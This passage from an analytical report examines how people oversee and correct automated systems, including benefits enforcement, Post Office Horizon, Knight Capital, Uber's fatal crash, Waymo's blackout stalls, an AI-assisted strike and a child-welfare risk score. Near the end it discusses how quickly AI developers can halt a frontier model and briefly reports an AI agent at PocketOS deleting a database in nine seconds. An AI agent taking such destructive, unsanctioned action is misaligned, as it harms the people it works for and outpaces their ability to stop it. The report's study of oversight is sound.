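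HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, restoring the payroll check at the start and adding ferry and Channel Tunnel records. Parents now have at least a month to reply before HMRC stops any money. Marks reports that almost half of the first 650 or so closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the 39% includes people whom the payroll check now removes in advance. Without them, the rate in the first rollout was also about half. The new rate may still rise if ineligible cases again take longer to close. The clearer improvement is that families who answer the letter keep receiving payments while HMRC checks.

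### One word in Australian law

In Australia, unemployed people who repeatedly miss appointments or other compulsory tasks move through a series of penalties under the Targeted Compliance Framework. At the last stage, they lose their income support for at least four weeks and have to apply again. Until April 2022, officials "must" reduce or cancel the payment under the law if they found persistent failures and no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", and officials also had to consider whether the penalty suited the person's circumstances. For example, someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon might not deserve it.

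The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that a computer had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 job seekers by July 2024. An official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decided whether each job seeker had a reasonable excuse and recorded the answer. If the answer was no, the computer cancelled the payment immediately. It cancelled the payments of another 45 people under a different provision after the government had ordered a pause.

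The program worked as designed, so some people would call this a legal error. It also fits Avižienis and colleagues' wider notion of failure, because the specification no longer described what the system was supposed to do.

An official took part in every one of these cases, but at the wrong step. The officials judged excuses. Neither the software nor their instructions included a step for considering whether cancellation was appropriate, and the officials did not consider it on their own initiative. Services Australia's quality checkers looked for decisions that departed from law and policy, but the agency believed that automatic cancellation complied with both. The employment department, which is responsible for the policy, tested its software against business rules, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman could not establish that anyone had tested it against the law.

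In April 2021, a year before the new wording became law, Services Australia staff asked the department to explain the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". The department replied that the bill was meant to support existing practice, and Services Australia apparently did not pursue the matter. Within the department, policy staff assumed that the lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers assumed that policy staff understood the new wording.

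Outside lawyers advising on a separate issue raised the problem in September 2023. The department took almost six weeks to request formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on July 4, nearly ten months after the first warning. The ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have paused them in September, but thought it knew enough to do so by March. Until July, the department left people at risk of losing a month's income, although a pause would have meant giving up little more than some penalties it might later have found lawful.

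The same system also had ordinary software faults, which the department's own staff were better at finding. They found two errors that had kept 1,165 job seekers in the penalty stage for too long. The repairs caused another error, which led to 99 wrong penalties before routine checks exposed it in February 2024. A further fault went unnoticed from 2018 until May 2024.

Another fault caused the computer to cancel payments about two days too soon. People whose payments were on hold had four weeks to get back in touch after the department told them what they had to do, but the computer counted from an earlier notice. According to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks*, the error dated from December 2020, and staff discovered it in September 2024 while changing the system. To spot it, an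 official looking at a cancelled payment would have had to find both notices and count the days.

### Putting the Australian decisions right

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), examined what happened to the 964 people whose payments the system had cancelled a total of 985 times. First Nations people made up 46% of this group but only 16% of those using the employment service. The department did not contact those affected until June 2025, more than three years after the earliest cancellations. In February 2025, Services Australia was still warning people that they might lose their payments under the rule the department had suspended in July 2024.

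The department chose to compensate only those who would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion properly. By December 2025, it had recommended compensation in 651 cases and repaid 604 people a total of A$872,964, or about A$1,445 each. The department assessed that about two thirds of the people should have kept their money, which gives a rough idea of how often a human decision would have changed the outcome. But officials made that assessment years later and under public criticism, so it may not match what busy staff would have decided in 2022.

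The Commonwealth Ombudsman judged the process unfair. People had to find old records to challenge a refusal, and had to make a separate claim if the lost payment had forced them to borrow money or pay late fees. The department's first letter did not include the date of the cancellation.

One figure in the report does support human interviews, which can uncover information missing from the file. Before people enter the penalty stage, Services Australia asks them whether they can manage their compulsory tasks. Between July and September 2024, 61% of its findings that someone could not manage were based on newly disclosed information. However, the ombudsman's staff noticed that the result depended heavily on how willing and able people were to explain private troubles to a stranger.

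The deadline fault may have harmed many more people. The ombudsman cites a Guardian article reporting that more than 300,000 Australians had payments cancelled illegally. According to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*, officials are this time searching their own data for people likely to qualify and inviting them to claim. Claimants will usually need only a written statement to recover lost income support.

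Cancellations for missing the four-week deadline resumed on October 26, 2026, with corrected dates. The penalties that require discretion remain paused. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan expects them to return in early 2027 with more human involvement. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations promises that decision-makers will consider factors such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness. The 2022 law also required digital safeguards, but the department was still consulting on a draft in September 2026.

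### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The program looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS sometimes spread a quarter's pay evenly over 13 weeks. For example, a roofer might earn $1,000 a week for seven weeks, lose her job and truthfully report no income for the other six. Spreading her $7,000 over 13 weeks gives $538 a week, so all six of her claims would look false. The problem was bad design more than malfunction, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, where a similar averaging rule was itself unlawful.

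MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant no longer used. If she did not answer within ten days, the program could find her guilty of fraud without an employee looking at the case. The state demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later re-examined nearly 63,000 fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015. It reversed about 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 in which an employee had a part. The better-known reversal rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 fully automated findings. A reversal meant the agency withdrew the accusation of fraud, though the claimant might still have received too much money.

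The two groups of cases may have differed from the start, so the comparison doesn't prove that employees halved the error rate. The 44% is the more worrying number for anyone who relies on human involvement as a safeguard. Employees who began with a case the computer had flagged and an unanswered questionnaire had little evidence that could clear the claimant unless they looked for it.

Claimants, their lawyers and the judges who heard appeals could see that something was wrong, but each appeal corrected only one case. Many people first learned of the accusation when the state took their tax refund, after the deadline to appeal had passed. In April 2015, claimants and a trade union sued in federal court, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that August. It completed its review in 2017 and refunded about $21 million. Refunds did not cover harms such as bankruptcy, so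 some claimants continued a separate case for damages. The Michigan Supreme Court allowed that case to proceed in July 2022, and the state settled it for $20 million that October.

### The Post Office's missing money

Sub-postmasters run most British post offices as independent businesses. From 1999, the Post Office gave them an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by a company that became part of Fujitsu. Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should hold, and the Post Office required sub-postmasters to make up any shortfall. More than 900 were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting based on Horizon's figures. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

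Software faults caused some of the shortfalls. In October 2015, a sub-postmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording a transfer of £8,000 in cash when the screen froze. She pressed the key again, and Horizon entered the transfer four times, creating a false shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu then found more than a hundred similar cases going back to 2010. Staff had corrected most of them individually without discovering the common cause, so the bug remained in Horizon for five years.

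Another bug, in 2010, removed discrepancies from the screens of about 60 branches but left them in the central records. A sub-postmaster who saw balanced accounts had no reason to call the helpline. Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss repairs, and one option was to change the branches' figures remotely. Notes of the meeting record a concern that publicity could affect court cases.

For years the Post Office denied that anyone outside a branch could alter the branch's accounts. The denial mattered because remote changes were another possible explanation for missing money. In 2019, after more than 550 sub-postmasters had sued, the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could add, change or delete branch data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. He ruled that the original version of the Horizon accounting system was "not remotely robust".

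There had been many chances to find this out sooner. Sub-postmasters complained from the beginning, but each could see only their own branch, and helpline staff told some of them that nobody else had the problem. Fujitsu's engineers kept logs of known errors. The magazine Computer Weekly published seven sub-postmasters' stories in 2009. In 2013, a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified for the prosecution had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office stopped relying on him as a witness but did not tell the people his evidence had helped convict.

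A public inquiry under the retired judge Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It concluded that senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of the Horizon system could make errors, yet maintained that its data were always accurate. At least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. The volume dealt mainly with harm and compensation and left individual responsibility for later.

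### The presumption that computers work

A change in English law made the sub-postmasters' defence harder. From 1984, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this rule in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, an official body that recommends legal reforms. The commission thought the rule impractical because it could exclude sound evidence, and because a certificate that the computer was working proved almost nothing if the person signing it had little technical knowledge. Courts went back to presuming that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence otherwise.

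Presuming that a machine was working properly is sensible for a clock or a till receipt that nobody disputes. It is much less sensible when a system fails silently, because the defendant needs evidence of the fault. In the Horizon cases, the error logs that could have rebutted the presumption belonged to Fujitsu, and the Post Office was both the prosecutor and the alleged victim. A sub-postmaster could ask for the logs only if she knew roughly what to ask for. Prosecutors already had a duty to disclose material that might help the defence, so the presumption did not cause the convictions by itself, but it allowed a court to treat an unexplained shortfall as a real one.

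From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on reforming the presumption that computers work correctly. Any reform would need to let defendants challenge complex software without making prosecutors prove the reliability of every text message and breathalyser. The law could require the owner of a disputed system to hand over its error logs, audit reports and record of changes before a court presumes that the system worked. Those records would have helped the sub-postmasters far more than a certificate that Horizon was working.

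### Reviewing old decisions one by one

Courts at first dealt with the Horizon convictions individually. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 in April 2021, but many sub-postmasters were elderly or wanted nothing more to do with the courts, and by early 2024 only about a hundred convictions had been overturned. In May 2024, Parliament passed a law quashing the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met certain conditions, without examining the evidence in each case. Scotland passed its own law soon afterwards. Ministers accepted that this would probably clear some people who had stolen money, and asked those claiming compensation to sign a statement that they had not stolen any.

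Individual review had the opposite risk, that innocent people would die with a conviction or never apply. Records were often missing after 20 years, so more careful review would not necessarily have separated the innocent from the guilty.

Choosing between paying everyone affected and reviewing each case is easier when a mistake has cost each person a modest sum. Australia's department recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 job seekers. Paying the other 313 the same average amount would have cost about A$450,000. Some of that money would have gone to people who had lost nothing, such as those who had already found a job, but the rest would have reached people who could not prove they had gone a month without income three years earlier. The department would also have avoided the cost of reviewing 985 decisions individually, and could have paid as soon as it had a list of names.

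## Accident investigations where people had little time to act

The officials in Britain and Australia had weeks or months to act on the warnings they received. When software trades shares or drives a car, the person supervising it may have only minutes or seconds. An intervention prevents the harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to take effect < time until the harm

Intervening late still helps when harm builds up gradually, as trading losses do, but it helps very little in a collision. Trading systems and test cars log events to a fraction of a second, so investigators can often measure how long people had to act.

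### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012 the broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of August 1 it lost more than $460 million because a technician had missed one of eight servers when installing an update. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, explains how the missed server led to the loss.

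Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Until 2003 the firm used a router function called Power Peg, which a counter stopped once it had traded as many shares as the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which it no longer used. Knight intended the 2012 update to replace Power Peg with new code. The new code used the same yes/no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. The eighth server did not get the update, so "yes" still started Power Peg there, without a working counter. A second technician could have spotted the omission, but Knight had no rule requiring a second check.

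At 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight began emailing staff about an error it labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived.

When trading began, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the firm's systems could not match to customers' orders. Their monitoring program did not display the account's limit, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace them. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading.

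In one attempted fix, Knight's team rolled back the new code on the seven servers where it was working correctly. The old code was safe only as long as no order switched it on. Orders still arrived with the setting at "yes", so those servers started running Power Peg too, and the problem grew. Suspecting the newest code was reasonable, and rollbacks ended most of the faults at Anthropic and OpenAI.

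In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. Together these positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. At that average pace, an automatic cut-off would have acted within about a second. If the loss grew steadily, a person who disconnected the router after five minutes would still have avoided almost nine tenths of it.

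Knight already had automatic cut-offs for some strategies in one of its trading groups. It also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without asking whether other systems could also send bad orders. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, according to the SEC (2013).

This case counts against the correction premise if correction depends on people watching a screen during trading. They noticed the failure almost at once but could not explain it, and acting on a wrong explanation made it worse. Human checks before trading began had a much better chance of working. A colleague could have compared the eight servers at any time in the days before August 1, and someone reading the emails would have had 89 minutes to act.

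### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, with a safety driver at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* traces how the software's classification of her changed.

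| Seconds before impact | Label | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detected her by radar |
| 5.2 | Other | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, by turns | Predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted no collision |
| 1.5 | Other | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
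| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began to slow down |

Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but each time the software gave her a new label, it discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to work out where she was heading.

Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms were common and braking hard for no reason is also dangerous. The delay was also meant to let the driver take over, but the system did not alert her when it began. By the time it ended, the car could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking merely to soften an impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

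Fortune (2019) reports that the driver was looking down towards her phone, watching a video. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. At 45 miles an hour, the car covered 20 metres a second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 30 metres before she brakes and, braking hard at 7 metres per second squared, another 29 metres before she stops. To stop in time, she would have had to notice Herzberg about three seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. A driver who waited for the alert would have had only a fifth of a second to react.

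An attentive driver could therefore have corrected the system's error, but Uber had little reason to assume that its driver would be attentive. The NTSB called prolonged distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the drop in vigilance that Bainbridge's theory predicts. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one, according to Fortune. The company filmed the driver but rarely reviewed the footage.

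The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The board does not determine legal liability. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

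Putting the driver first makes sense when asking whose action could have prevented this crash. Uber's choices matter more for preventing the next one, since the company could expect some drivers to lose concentration over thousands of hours of testing. Its changes after the crash also suggest this. Uber made the Volvo's braking system available during tests, and it told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

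### Too many questions at once in San Francisco

Waymo's robotaxis carry no safety driver. When the software is uncertain, it can send a question to a remote agent, who gives advice but does not steer. Only a US-based response team can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes sent requests for a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

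In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reports no notable difficulty in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, the agents fell behind, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, which leaves fewer than 64 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car.

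Waymo points out that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark intersection, the cars would have made more than four successful crossings for each long stop.

The city's account focuses on the exceptions. The SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled Waymo blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14. Staff asked the company to move the car at 5:28 and called again at 5:55 to ask when its team would arrive. The ambulance was 40 minutes late.

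Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because cancelling new trips does not clear cars already stuck. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and the internet, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing them may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if each agent deals with one car at a time. The city concedes that it cannot fully separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut using its records.

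Waymo (2026) says that in February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles. Suppose each car sends one request an hour and each request takes an agent one minute to answer. Agents then receive about 50 requests a minute and can answer 70. If the requests are independent, more than 70 will arrive in fewer than one minute in 200, so staffing looks sufficient.

If a power cut affects 400 of the cars and each sends a question every ten minutes, those cars send 40 questions a minute and the other 2,600 send 43, for a total of 83. The queue grows by 13 a minute at first. After ten minutes, a car joining the queue waits nearly two minutes, about the length of stop that California counts as a "stoppage event". If a larger disaster led 1,000 cars to send a question every five minutes, agents would receive 233 questions a minute, more than three times what they could answer.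 A company that staffs for the average day will have too few agents whenever many cars meet the same unfamiliar input at once.

Waymo has since reduced the number of confirmation requests its cars send. It can mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to cross with fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights also triggers an internal alert now. These changes replace some review of individual cases with monitoring of the whole system. Cars now cross more dark intersections without a person's confirmation, so the software has to handle them well. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, although agents had confirmed some of them.

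California also set time limits in rules it adopted in April 2026. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. They must also direct their fleets to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) dates the first public consultation to April 2025, before the power cut, so the rules were not simply a response to it. They would have spared dispatchers the long waits on hold, but answering calls quickly does not by itself clear stopped cars from the road. San Francisco also wants companies to write emergency plans that expand as their fleets grow, and to test those plans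 with the city.

In August 2026 the CPUC (2026) approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan and an expansion of its service. But unusual conditions have continued to cause trouble. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes how cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco that day. In November the company paused its service there after several cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

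Regulators also barred Waymo from California's freeways from November 11. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of its cars had entered a closed construction zone and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo restricted freeway driving elsewhere too. It then issued a recall, a software update to deal with closed freeway lanes and intersections where police direct traffic, according to *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan). Here the regulator was the overseer, and it used its power to stop the system after repeated incidents, without needing a disaster first.

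### The school in Minab

The evidence about the next case is much weaker because the official findings are still secret. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, an American strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, had recommended the site as a target.

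Bloomberg's sources, officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, blamed the strike on flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI, according to a partisan newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The newsletter's title goes too far, since the Pentagon has published no such conclusion. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported calls in Congress for the findings to be released. They were still unpublished on November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

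Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. According to EconoTimes, the retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final call, but the outlet does not present this as a finding.

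If a person approved the target, the important unknowns are what that person could see and how much time they had. An officer who checks a recommendation against the same outdated image is in the same position as the benefits clerk who reads the false zero. Newsweek reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many people presumably shared that work, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on the school. But since a building does not move, commanders had set the pace themselves unless they had another reason to hurry, and they could have allowed time to obtain a new image.

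It is also unclear whether this was a technical failure. If Maven presented old data as current, it probably was. If analysts knew the data were old and went ahead, the error was in their judgment or their orders. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the case cannot show that AI caused the strike or that a more careful reviewer would have prevented it.

### Stopping in time, and stopping safely

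AI developers now face the same problem with their own models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a central system that can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That time does not include noticing the problem or deciding to give the order. In August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing and expected staff to pause the activity after that. If an alert took the full 30 minutes and a manager needed five more to decide, the halt would take less than 2% of the total time. OpenAI may have shortened the earlier steps since then. A stop like this could interrupt a model that spends hours probing a network, but the agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds.

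Halting a training job is fairly safe, because the company loses some computing time and can usually resume from a saved copy. Knight could have disconnected its router, which would have delayed some customers' orders. Stopping a car is riskier. Sudden braking can cause a crash behind it, and a car that waits at an intersection may keep its passenger safe but block an ambulance. Waymo's fallback for uncertain situations suited one car on an ordinary day but not dozens in the same streets. For a benefits agency, the safe fallback is usually to keep paying while someone checks, as HMRC now does when parents answer its letter.

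A supervisor also needs authority to stop a system before anyone knows what is wrong with it. Knight's engineers looked for the cause, a sensible way to repair software, while the firm kept losing about $10 million a minute. The SEC faulted the firm for giving them no clear guidance on when to disconnect. Knight could have had a simple rule to disconnect the router if a position exceeded its limit and nobody could explain it within two minutes. Such a rule will sometimes stop a healthy system, but that is acceptable where stopping does little harm. When even two minutes is too long, software can stop the system and a person can decide whether to restart it.

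## How reviewers handled wrong scores in real work

Staff who answer the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, spend 25 to 35 minutes on a typical call, much longer than the seconds a safety driver has to brake. In 2016, the county began giving them computer-generated risk scores, some of which were wrong because of a software fault. Researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether working reviewers can make sound decisions despite a faulty system, since deliberately giving child-protection staff wrong scores would be unethical.

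### A score from 1 to 20

When someone reports a concern about a child, a call screener takes down the details, looks up the family in the county's records and recommends whether to send an investigator. State law requires an investigation of alleged abuse, so staff have discretion mostly over reports of neglect. The records contain hundreds of items, such as earlier reports and time in jail, and screeners cannot weigh them all on every call. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool condenses them into one number.

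*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version of the tool. For each child, one model estimated the chance that the authorities would remove the child from home, and another the chance of a further report. The tool converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, each covering a twentieth of cases. The screener saw only the highest score across both models and all the children in the report. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", but staff could still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approved.

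The fault was in the live database queries, which wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs. A father with two earlier reports, for example, might be recorded as having none. Missing records could also raise a score, because some records lower it. Receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45% of families, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

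### What the staff did

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions from January 2015 to July 2016, before the county had the tool, with decisions from August 2016 to December 2017. They excluded cases without a score, cases the law required staff to investigate, and families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports.

Staff did use the tool, and they chose different reports to investigate after it was introduced. They still investigated about 45% of reports overall, probably because the county investigates as many as it has staff for. But among cases whose recalculated score qualified for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

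They did not simply follow the number on the screen, though.

| Cases after the tool arrived | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases shown as mandatory | 66% |
| Cases wrongly shown as mandatory | 57% |
| Shown score 11 to 15, recalculated score higher | Almost 60% |
| Shown score 11 to 15, recalculated score the same or lower | About 30% |

The first two rows differ, and so do the last two, so the displayed score and label did not settle every decision. For cases that should have been mandatory, staff also investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

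The results of the investigations suggest that reviewers often chose well. Investigators, who never see the score, visited the families. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county later provided services to more than half of those whose risk the tool had understated, compared with 15% of the others.

The result for the mandatory label is less impressive. Staff rejected 43% of the wrong labels, but they also rejected a large share of the correct ones (somewhat less than 34%, the rate for all mandatory labels combined). Some of those refusals may have been right, because risk is only one reason to investigate, and a family may have had a visit the week before.

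### Offsetting an error without noticing it

The pattern in the table could arise even if nobody noticed a wrong score. Suppose a screener never looks at the score and, based on the call and the records, decides to investigate 30% of moderate-risk families and 60% of high-risk ones. If a fault made some high-risk families look moderate, her decisions would not change, and a researcher would find roughly the same gap as in the last two rows. The change after the tool arrived shows that staff as a whole did not ignore it, but they may have relied on it mainly when they were unsure after the call. That would still have protected children, but it is a different skill from recognising that a system has failed.

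De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff's access to other information was a key reason for the result. Screeners had heard the call and could open the original records, which were correct. The clerk in the housing example had only a file with the same false zero the program had used. Many of the Allegheny staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool did not show its inputs, and the researchers are unsure whether that helped. A line reading "earlier reports: 0" might have exposed the fault, or might have persuaded screeners that they did not need to open the records.

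There are other reasons for caution. Many of the errors were small, so following the wrong score would often have led to the same decision. The recalculated score estimates risk better than the faulty one, but it can still be wrong about a child. Some scores differed because the facts of a case, such as who the suspected perpetrator was, had changed since the call. And because the study is retrospective, the researchers could not test, for example, how staff would have decided without access to the records.

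Screeners offset many of the errors but did not know about the fault, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022). They would have had trouble diagnosing it. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed screeners. They found that staff did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them, according to a research review by Allegheny County DHS. Some staff reran the tool with slightly different details to work out how it behaved. A screener in that position cannot tell whether a surprisingly low score reflects a missing record or one that the model gives little weight.

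Checks on the data as a whole were more likely to find the cause, but they were weak. In 2019 Allegheny County DHS admitted that its original quality checks had been insufficient and that it had relied on analysts to spot unusual data by hand. It was building a program to flag significant changes in an input's values. It also disclosed that some inputs had been calculated from database tables of finished records, although during a call the data were still in temporary tables. That could produce false zeros, but the county does not say that it caused these.

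Cheng and Chouldechova date the repair to February 2019, two and a half years after the tool's launch. According to the county's review, the fault occurred in the tool's first year. The later date is more convincing because the researchers had mismatched scores from as late as July 2018.

### Did experience help?

Cheng and Chouldechova also tested whether experienced staff were better at offsetting the errors, using 14,475 reports from December 2016 to July 2018. Among reports with the same displayed score, staff were 27 percentage points more likely to investigate when that score was too low than when it was correct. The difference fell to 12 points after the researchers adjusted for the month, the supervisor and the details of the case. That is still substantial, but the unadjusted comparison overstated how well staff offset the errors.

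Experience made no clear difference. In cases without the mandatory label, the adjusted figure was about 14 points for senior screeners, who had worked there before the tool, and 15 for junior screeners, who had not. This makes earlier training a less likely explanation for the original result, although junior screeners may have learned from senior colleagues. Junior screeners followed the score slightly more closely, with each extra point on it raising the chance of an investigation by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for senior screeners.

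When a score was too high, staff investigated only about 4 percentage points less often than when it was correct, and the researchers found no reliable difference in cases without a mandatory label. Screeners may have considered a missed case of neglect worse than an unnecessary visit, which is defensible, but human review gave families little protection against a score that wrongly made them look dangerous.

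The fault also distorted the evidence on race. White children were more likely to have scores that were too high, so staff appeared to investigate Black children 3.5 percentage points more often than white children with the same displayed score. The gap almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for the scoring errors. An auditor who trusted the displayed scores could have blamed the screeners for a difference the software had created.

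### The cost of independent judgment

A reviewer who relies on her own judgment will also reject some correct scores. Over the two years to November 2018, staff investigated 61% of reports with the mandatory label and 31% of those the tool rated low. The Associated Press reported on research that found social workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time.

The county believes that some of these refusals were mistakes. Many involved older children with long histories with social services, whose latest report did not sound like abuse or neglect. Hospital data confirmed that such children face a higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm. Staff rejected 39% of mandatory labels in this period, partly because some scores were faulty, so that figure does not measure how often they were wrong to override.

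The county commissioned two evaluations of the overall effect. The first covered December 2016 to May 2018, while the fault was present. It found no increase in the share of children investigated, but more of those investigated turned out to need further help. It found no sign that individual screeners had become more consistent, though with 11 screeners it could have detected only a very large change.

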